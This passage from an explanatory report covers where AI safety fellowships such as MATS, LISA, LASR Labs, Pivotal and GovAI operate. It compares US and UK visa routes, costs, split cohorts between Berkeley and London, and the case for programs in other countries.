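| Meera, licensed London employer | Skilled Worker, from inside the UK | June 14, 2027 |
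| Meera, the same employer | Skilled Worker, from India | Mid-May 2027 |

Renata's J-1 lets her stay for 30 days after the program, until May 10, but she can't work during that time. Before the nonprofit can file a petition, the Department of Labor must certify the wage and working conditions, which takes at least a week. If the nonprofit files by April 23 and pays for a fast decision, USCIS should respond within 15 working days, by May 14. She could then start the following Monday. Lawyers would prefer to file before the program ends, but that is almost impossible when the offer comes in the last week. If MATS has also given her an extension, her sponsor can extend her J-1 before April 10, and she can keep doing funded research while she waits.

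The company's offer comes a few weeks too late for the 2027 H-1B lottery. The company can't register Renata until March 2028, and even if she is selected, she can't start until that October, almost 18 months after the offer. A twelve-month extension would keep her in Berkeley only until late April 2028, plus the 30-day grace period. She would then need another four months of J-1 research or would have to go home. An O-1 could let her start in the summer of 2027, but only if she already had most of the evidence.

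Meera's GAE permission runs for 14 days after the program ends on April 9, so she has to apply by April 23. If her new employer issues a certificate of sponsorship on April 16 and she applies the same day, she should get a decision within eight weeks, by June 11, according to the government's guide, *Skilled Worker visa*. She can stay in Britain while she waits, but she can't start the job. She also can't travel abroad, because leaving would withdraw her application. If the decision takes the full eight weeks, she will go two months without pay. If a faster decision is available for a fee, she could start in late April or early May.

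Meera might do better to fly home and apply from there. Applications from abroad usually take about three weeks after the identity appointment, so she could be back in London by mid-May. A visitor would have to do this anyway because of the ban on switching, but could still take the job after a flight and a few weeks' delay. Whether the employer already has a license matters more. If it has to apply for one, Meera's permission will probably run out first, and she might not start until July.

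### Is the easiest city to enter also the easiest to stay in?

Berkeley is the simplest place for Renata to do the MATS fellowship because MATS arranges her J-1, and she can stay there for the whole extension. But if a company wants to hire her afterwards, she may have to wait more than a year and could lose the visa lottery. London is harder for her to enter unless LASR or GovAI supports her visa, but a licensed employer there could have her working within weeks.

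A French fellow has an easier choice because he can come to London as a visitor, if an officer accepts that his research fits the rules, and return a few weeks after the program with a Skilled Worker visa. London is also the better choice for someone on the US entry-ban list who gets a British work visa, because the ban would block an H-1B as well as a J-1.

The kind of employer can reverse this. Someone who wants to work at Redwood or METR could start in Berkeley almost as quickly as at a London nonprofit, and without a £41,700 minimum salary, although US wage rules would apply. A fellow who wants to join Anthropic or OpenAI could ask to start in the company's London office. After she had worked there for a year, the company could try to move her to California on an L-1. That visa has no lottery, but she couldn't get it if an earlier J-1 had left her bound by the home-residence rule.

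## Why do programs open, move or split cohorts between cities?

Early MATS fellows had to do the main program in Berkeley, and those who won an extension usually went to London. MATS has since opened both phases in both cities, Pivotal and GovAI have moved to London, and PIBBSS has scheduled a cohort in Cape Town. Organizers have publicly explained some of these decisions, but for others the best evidence comes from grants, job advertisements and timing.

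### From Stanford to Berkeley

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group that works on threats to humanity's future. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) describes a six-week trial in which Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored every participant. In the final phase, each participant wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Participants needed a lot of Hubinger's time for this work, but they could have done it almost anywhere.

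According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the next round had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and the fellows spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) listed "fostering an academic community in Berkeley" as one of the program's aims. Some of the mentors came from organizations with offices there, such as the Alignment Research Center.

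Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, paid $1,008,127 towards that cohort. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* gives the same reason as the organizers for holding the program in Berkeley, which was to connect fellows with alignment researchers there.

MATS chose its building for the same reason. In summer 2023, most fellows worked in an office next to Constellation, which made it easy for mentors and seminar speakers at Constellation to visit, according to Rocket and colleagues.

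### Why did MATS put its extension in London?

MATS used London before LISA existed. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 for Conjecture, an AI safety company, to provide an office and operations support for the London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2023) added $245,000 the following April for the third cohort's London extension. The grants show what the London site cost to start, but not why London was chosen.

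MATS later explained why it used London, in a review of the extension that ran from April to July 2024. It said fellows could get permission to do independent research there for up to six months, while the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three. Some mentors lived in time zones close to London's, and fellows who went there could stay with others from their cohort. By then, London also had the largest group of AI safety researchers outside the Bay Area.

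The visa reason fits the timetable of the winter 2024–25 cohort particularly well. MATS scheduled the main program from January 6 to March 14 (68 days) and the extension from April 14 to August 2 (111 days). Someone who entered the United States on ESTA could do the main program within the 90-day limit but couldn't fit the extension into another 90-day visit. Someone on a B-1 who stayed from the start of the main program to the end of the extension would have needed 209 days, and MATS gave 180 as the maximum. A fellow who moved to London between the two phases could do each as a visitor, provided a British officer accepted her work as independent research.

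London also suited the extension because MATS found that mentors were less involved in that phase and fellows relied more on research managers. MATS could therefore hold the main program near the mentors and the longer extension in a place where visitors could stay longer.

The table shows how this arrangement changed.

| Cohort | Main program | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Berkeley, after five weeks online | London, in an office provided by Conjecture |
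| Summer 2023 | Berkeley | LISA for most fellows; Berkeley, Prague or remote also possible |
| Winter 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Berkeley | London by default |
| Summer 2025 | Berkeley by default; London for a few fellows | London by default |
| Summer 2026 | Berkeley, London or remote, depending on the mentor | London, Berkeley or remote |
| Autumn 2026 | Berkeley and London | London, Berkeley, another hub or remote |

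### A main program in both cities

MATS first used London for the main program as an exception. In its terms for summer 2025, MATS expected fellows to come to Berkeley unless their mentor was in the UK and preferred them in London, or unless they couldn't get a US visa before the program started. Some fellows therefore went to London to be near their mentor, while others went because of visa problems even though their mentor was in California.

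London gradually became a regular location for MATS. The call for the winter 2026 cohort advertised MATS offices in Berkeley and London. For summer 2026, MATS assigned fellows to Berkeley, London or remote work based on their mentor's preference, though most were still due to go to Berkeley. By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* described a main program at offices in Berkeley and London, without calling either the default.

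MATS went from two cohorts a year to three when its first autumn cohort started on September 28, 2026. It said the change was meant to expand capacity for research and training. With two 12-week programs and a 10-week one, MATS now runs a main program for 34 weeks of the year instead of 24. It can therefore use the same offices, housing and staff for more of the year, which may be another reason for the change, though MATS hasn't said so.

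London's role in the extension has also become more complicated. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 fellows, compared with 36 in 2024. They work in London, in Berkeley and remotely from other cities. If MATS ran three six-month cohorts of that size a year, it would have an average of 105 to 120 extension fellows at any time, and more if some stayed for a full year.

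MATS is hiring permanent London staff to handle this growth. Its *Office Manager (London)* (2026) advertises a full-time job at an office on Central Street, in space run by the co-working company Fora. The manager will look after key cards, catering and meeting rooms and help fellows settle in. MATS also advertised for two program managers in London to run the extension. This much hiring suggests that the London office is meant for more than a few people with visa problems.

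### How did LISA start?

LISA grew out of the MATS extension. Mike Brozowski managed MATS's business operations in London before he co-founded LISA, and Joe Murray, LISA's operations lead, had also worked on the London program. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who ran MATS, also co-founded LISA and sat on its board. The office opened in September 2023, in time for the summer cohort's extension.

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued for London when they publicly announced LISA in February 2024. They said it was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up a safety institute, and the founders said researchers and policymakers in London were within 30 minutes of each other. They also thought that British immigration rules were easier on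 researchers than American ones, and that London's transport links would make it a good base for visitors from the rest of Europe.

The most distinctive argument for a London office was that it could reach people who would not or could not move to California. London already had many researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety, but some of them had visa problems, partners or families, or simply preferred to live in Britain.

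The founders also wanted to help fellows after their programs ended. They argued that strong MATS graduates often struggled to find jobs because existing organizations had few openings, and that researchers who worked alone were less productive. At LISA, a former fellow could rent a desk near possible collaborators, and a new organization could find its first employees. They thought an ordinary co-working office would be less useful because the people at nearby desks couldn't quickly check a safety idea for flaws.

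In its first months, LISA hosted Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. It also hosted the MATS extension, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and ARENA, which teaches technical skills. Researchers employed by universities and companies elsewhere used it too. This mix made LISA more useful to each program because fellows could meet people from several organizations at lunch.

LISA also published a budget when it asked for donations. The basic budget was $1.22 million a year for an office with room for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 per researcher. Free or cheaper desks for individuals and new organizations would raise the total to $2.28 million, and LISA's own research fellowships would bring it to $3.74 million. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months.

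The founders made their case for London while asking for money, so it was bound to be favorable. An AI company's London office may have no safety team, and British visa rules help only researchers who qualify for one of the routes. But several programs have chosen to use the founders' office, which is better evidence of its value than the founders' description.

### Pivotal, GovAI and LASR Labs

Pivotal used to run its fellowship in Switzerland. By May 2024, it was advising fellows on how to enter the UK, so it had moved the program to London or was about to. It now works from LISA, an office that also houses other fellowships. Pivotal probably moved partly to find mentors more easily, because each fellow needs one and Britain has many more safety researchers than Switzerland. A ready-made office would also have saved a small organization a lot of work. Visas are a weaker explanation, because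 the move made entry harder for fellows from the EU, who can work in Switzerland much more easily than in Britain.

GovAI started at the University of Oxford and later moved to London, probably because government departments, the AI Security Institute and the policy teams of AI companies are there. A governance fellow in London can meet a civil servant and be back at work within an hour or two, while the trip from Oxford would take most of the afternoon. This explanation is an inference, as is the one for Pivotal's move. Visas can't explain GovAI's move, since the same national rules apply in both cities.

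LASR Labs says it previously ran as AI Safety Hub Labs. It was using the new name by February 2024, when Fox and colleagues listed it among LISA's programs. The new name stands for London AI Safety Research, which ties the program more firmly to the city. The program has also grown from 12 weeks to 13, but it has stayed at LISA.

These three programs and the MATS extension are all in London, and each gained from the others being there. A researcher who moves there to supervise a LASR team can mentor a Pivotal fellow the next season, and a fellow who finishes one program can apply to another without changing cities. This clustering makes London more attractive to the next program, even if the original reasons for choosing the city get no stronger.

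### The case for Cambridge

Cambridge organizers see their city as a complement to London and Berkeley rather than a rival, with many talented people and fewer constraints on space. One group there started with a week in which independent researchers could meet collaborators and turn ideas into grant proposals. Those who won a grant could then stay, work from the group's office and get help with visas and accommodation.

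This approach makes sense for a small city. Cambridge has few employers for fellows, but its university steadily produces mathematicians and computer scientists, some of whom might try AI safety if they didn't have to move. ERA can also keep its Cambridge cohort together more easily than a program in central London could, where people may live an hour apart.

The organizers' claim about space is harder to assess. Fellows need housing as well as desks, and Cambridge is an expensive city with many students. A summer program may avoid much of the competition for rooms because many of them are away, but ERA's winter program runs from January to March, when students are in town.

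### Which reasons have the best evidence?

Organizers have stated several motives outright. Others fit what they did but remain guesses.

| Motive | Where it seems to have mattered | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Being near mentors | MATS's move to Berkeley, and its London main program | Strong; MATS says so |
| Visas | MATS's London extension and its London fallback | Strong; MATS says so |
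| Growth | MATS's third annual cohort | Strong; MATS says so |
| Reaching people who can't or won't move | LISA | Strong; its founders say so |
| Closeness to government | LISA and GovAI | Stated for LISA, plausible for GovAI |
| Office space | MATS's own London office, and programs in Cambridge | Plausible for MATS, stated for Cambridge |
| Housing supply | MATS's second site | Plausible |
| Lower costs | None of these decisions | Weak |

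MATS gave visas as a reason for its London extension, but visas are now a weaker reason to send foreign fellows there. When the extension lasted four months, a visitor could complete it in London but not in the US on an ESTA. It now lasts 6 or 12 months, which equals or exceeds the six months a visitor can stay in Britain. MATS also helps fellows get a J-1 visa for Berkeley but offers no visa support in London. A Brazilian with no right to work in either country would have found the extension easier to do in London in 2024, but would probably find it easier in Berkeley in 2027.

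Where mentors live explains MATS's full main program in London better than visas do. Once enough mentors live in Britain, it makes little sense to fly their fellows to California and have them meet by video. Visas explain why London is available, but MATS could have kept just a few desks at LISA for fellows whose J-1s were late.

MATS probably has its own London premises because it needed more office space. In 2024, each extension fellow received a separate invoice for using LISA, which created extra work for everyone involved. Extension cohorts have since doubled in size. LISA, whose basic budget was for 120 people in total, also has to house LASR, Pivotal and its permanent tenants. MATS could easily have outgrown LISA, though neither organization has given that as the reason.

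Housing could have a similar effect. MATS provides housing for every fellow in Berkeley, so each additional fellow there needs another furnished bed for 10 to 12 weeks. In London, MATS gives fellows a housing stipend and they find their own rooms. That makes it easier for MATS to add fellows in London at short notice.

Saving money is the least convincing motive. At LISA's 2024 prices, a basic desk cost about $2,350 for 12 weeks, less than a sixth of the stipend MATS now pays for a program of that length, so even a free office would save only a small part of the cost of a fellow. For the extension, MATS lists the same $7,680 a month for stipend and housing wherever the fellow works, so it doesn't appear to save money by sending people to one city over the other.

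### What does a second site cost?

A second office needs its own staff. MATS offers £55,000 to £80,000 a year for its London office manager. If the office had 40 fellows at a time, this salary would add about £1,400 to £2,000 a year per desk, or £320 to £460 for a 12-week stay. MATS can afford this, but a program that sent five fellows to a second city would pay eight times as much per person for the same manager.

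The two program managers, at £75,000 to £130,000 each, will run the extension in every location, so MATS would need most of their work even if it had only one office. Splitting the team between London and Berkeley still makes coordination harder. London is usually eight hours ahead, so joint meetings have to take place at the start of Berkeley's day and the end of London's.

Immigration rules make a second site useful to fellows, but they also make it harder for MATS to staff. MATS can't currently sponsor UK work visas for employees, so an experienced manager in Berkeley can take over in London only if she already has the right to work there. For the program manager jobs, MATS will consider people who live in the EU and travel to London for kickoffs, retreats and other important dates.

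Sharing an office can reduce some of this duplication. During the 2024 extension, MATS's London team started a weekly series of short talks by fellows and others, then handed it over to LISA, which was already hosting talks by outside speakers. MATS's fellows could then attend both series without MATS having to organize either. Now that MATS has its own office, it may have to arrange more events itself or send fellows across town.

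#### A divided cohort

Fellows lose some contact with their peers when a program splits a cohort between cities. If 40 of 60 fellows are in Berkeley and 20 are in London, a London fellow has 19 peers in the building instead of 59. If the program has seven tracks, as MATS does, she might have only two others from her own track, and a biosecurity fellow could easily be the only one in London.

A group of 20 may still be large enough for fellows to make the contacts they need, since the typical fellow in the 2023 and 2024 cohorts gained about five professional contacts. A smaller group can also be an advantage at events. Twenty fellows visiting a London company would have a better chance of talking to someone than the whole winter cohort had at its crowded FAR Labs lunch.

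The loss is probably greatest for a fellow who goes to London because she couldn't get a US visa. Her mentor and three stream colleagues might be in Berkeley, where they start work as she finishes for the day. She would share an office with other people, but not with those who know her project. A fellow whose mentor chose London wouldn't have this problem.

Housing adds to the separation. In Berkeley, MATS fellows have traditionally shared housing as well as meals and an office, so they see each other in the evenings and at weekends. London fellows who rent their own rooms could end up in different parts of the city. Renata would also have to find a room within days of a visa refusal, when the best ones for January might be gone.

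#### Is London second best?

MATS has often described London in terms that suggest it is the lesser option. It called the London office a "fallback" for people without a US visa. Even for autumn 2026, when Berkeley and London were both official locations, it preferred fellows to come to Berkeley unless their stream was in London. This advice was accurate when nearly all the mentors were in California, but it may lead fellows in London to think the real program is elsewhere.

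The perception that London is second best could also become true. If mentors think the strongest fellows go to Berkeley, they will prefer to be there too, and London will have fewer mentors to attract the next cohort. MATS can prevent this by giving London complete streams with mentors who work in the building, as it has begun to do. London may also be stronger than Berkeley in some fields. Someone who wants to work with the AI Security Institute, for example, has little reason to prefer Berkeley.

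#### What fellows have said

MATS's review of the 2024 extension is the closest thing to a survey about split sites, though it covers only the extension. Of the 36 fellows, 45 percent worked at LISA and 45 percent worked remotely. MATS had earlier reported that 56 percent of those accepted would go to LISA. That would be about 20 people, but 16 went, so around four seem to have changed their plans and worked remotely.

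Remote fellows mainly cited visa problems and personal reasons for working remotely. The London option therefore didn't solve the visa problem for everyone, even when the extension was short enough to attend as a visitor. Some fellows already living in the United States also preferred working from home to moving back to the Berkeley office, but gave no reason beyond personal preference.

Of those who signed up for LISA, 58 percent worked there consistently, 25 percent less often, and 17 percent rarely or never. The sample was probably tiny, since these percentages match seven, three and two people out of twelve. The figures still suggest that giving fellows desks near other researchers doesn't guarantee they will use them.

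Fellows appreciated the freedom of the extension, but some felt isolated or missed the energy of the main program. Former fellows advised the next group to expect much more independence than in Berkeley and to introduce themselves to people at the office, even if it felt awkward. They suggested that remote fellows at least visit London or Berkeley. Others wanted regular discussions across the whole cohort, especially for those working remotely.

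London doesn't explain all of this. The extension had fewer events and less mentoring by design, so its fellows would probably have felt more alone in Berkeley too. The review draws on two surveys with 16 and 18 respondents, and most of the 16 had worked at LISA. A better test would compare main-program fellows in both cities, ideally separating London fellows whose mentor was there from those who had come because of a visa.

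After the review, MATS considered several remedies, including formal events at the start and end of the extension and regular meetings for the whole cohort to share progress. It could use the same methods for a split main program. If all the fellows spent the first week together, they would know whom to message later. But fellows without US visas, who need that week most, couldn't attend it in Berkeley, so it would have to be in London or a third country.

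### Programs in other countries

PIBBSS has gone furthest from the usual cities. It was one of the programs that used LISA in its early days, and its next cohort will be in Cape Town. Fellows who live and work together there can support each other socially, but most would have to rely on remote contact with mentors and employers. Cape Town is only one or two hours ahead of London, so calls to British mentors are easy, but calls to California are difficult.

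TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, trains people locally in Australia. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also distributes grants for the funding platform Manifund, gave TARA a grant and explained why in a review of another Australian project. He had visited Australian conferences for five years and thought the local talent was quite strong. MATS had accepted about 12 Australians by then, around 4 percent of its alumni, and he thought they had done well.

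Kidd pointed out that Australians can get work visas for Britain and the United States fairly easily, including the E-3, which the United States reserves for Australians. They can therefore train in Sydney or Melbourne and move to London or the Bay Area for a job. On this view, a local program prepares people to work in the hubs and doesn't have to replace those hubs.

His figures also show the limits of this argument. Australia has about 0.3 percent of the world's population but accounted for 4 percent of MATS alumni, so Australians were already heavily overrepresented. They may still benefit from TARA, especially if they are at an earlier stage than MATS requires. But a similar program in a country whose citizens struggle to get visas would reach more people who have no other way to take part in person.

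As early as 2023, MATS offered extension fellows an office in continental Europe, Fixed Point in Prague. Most chose LISA in London instead, and none seems to have gone to Prague, unless MATS counted those who did as remote. Prague was probably cheaper than London, and EU citizens could have worked there without a visa, but the fellows apparently cared more about going where the others were going.

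Anthropic's remote fellows in Canada have the legal advantages of a program location, without a cohort gathered in one place. A Canadian fellow could rent a desk near other AI researchers in Toronto or Montreal, but would have to arrange it herself.

These cases are few and differ too much for a fair comparison of results. PIBBSS moves researchers to a new city, TARA trains people where they live, and MATS offered desks to fellows who had finished a main program. If TARA's graduates did worse in the job market than MATS's, it could simply be because they started with less experience.

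### Should programs go to people, or people to hubs?

The best argument for holding programs in more countries is that many good applicants can't move. LISA's founders made this argument for London, and it applies even more to Bangalore or Lagos, where applicants may have trouble entering both Britain and the United States. In MATS's 2024 extension survey, 30 to 50 percent of respondents raised concerns about visas and location, including the lack of a local research community in India.

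Far fewer people also have to cross a border for a local program. If a program in Bangalore had 20 Indian fellows and flew in four mentors for the first week, only the mentors would need permission to enter India, whereas all 20 fellows would need visas if the program were in the United States. The mentors could continue by video, as many already do. Unlike remote fellows, the fellows would see each other in person every day, and parents who live in Bangalore could go home to their children in the evening.

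A local program may also help people who enter the field later, because a few former fellows who stay in the city can mentor beginners, organize talks and eventually start an organization. If everyone with talent leaves for Berkeley, the local community has to start again each year. London, for example, benefited when some of the people who ran the MATS extension there went on to found LISA.

But London already had advantages that most cities lack: Google DeepMind, thousands of software engineers and a government interested in AI safety. LISA brought together people who were mostly in the area already. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a program could create a hub in a city with few mentors and no employers.

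Graduates of even a good fellowship in a city with no AI safety employers would have to find remote work, win a grant or emigrate, and emigrating would subject them to the visa rules they had avoided by staying. Even among the 2024 MATS extension fellows, many of whom had spent months in Berkeley and London, three of the 18 who answered the follow-up survey had no paid position about five months later. Some respondents worried that there were few opportunities outside the Bay Area.

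Mentors are the other constraint. MATS has long considered mentors' time its main bottleneck, and a program that opens a new site must either spread its existing mentors more thinly or recruit new ones. It can recruit local mentors if researchers already live in the new city and no existing program uses them, as was the case in London. Otherwise, fellows at the new site work from an office there and meet their mentors by video call.

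The argument for bringing people to hubs is strongest for someone who can get a visa and wants a job at an organization that hires in one city. An Australian with an offer from MATS can go to Berkeley with little legal difficulty, and a local program would have to be very good to match it. A Nigerian researcher in Lagos can't normally enter the United States, and may not persuade a British immigration officer that she is a visitor. If neither LASR nor GovAI has a place for her, she may only be able to join a cohort in person if somebody starts one in Lagos.
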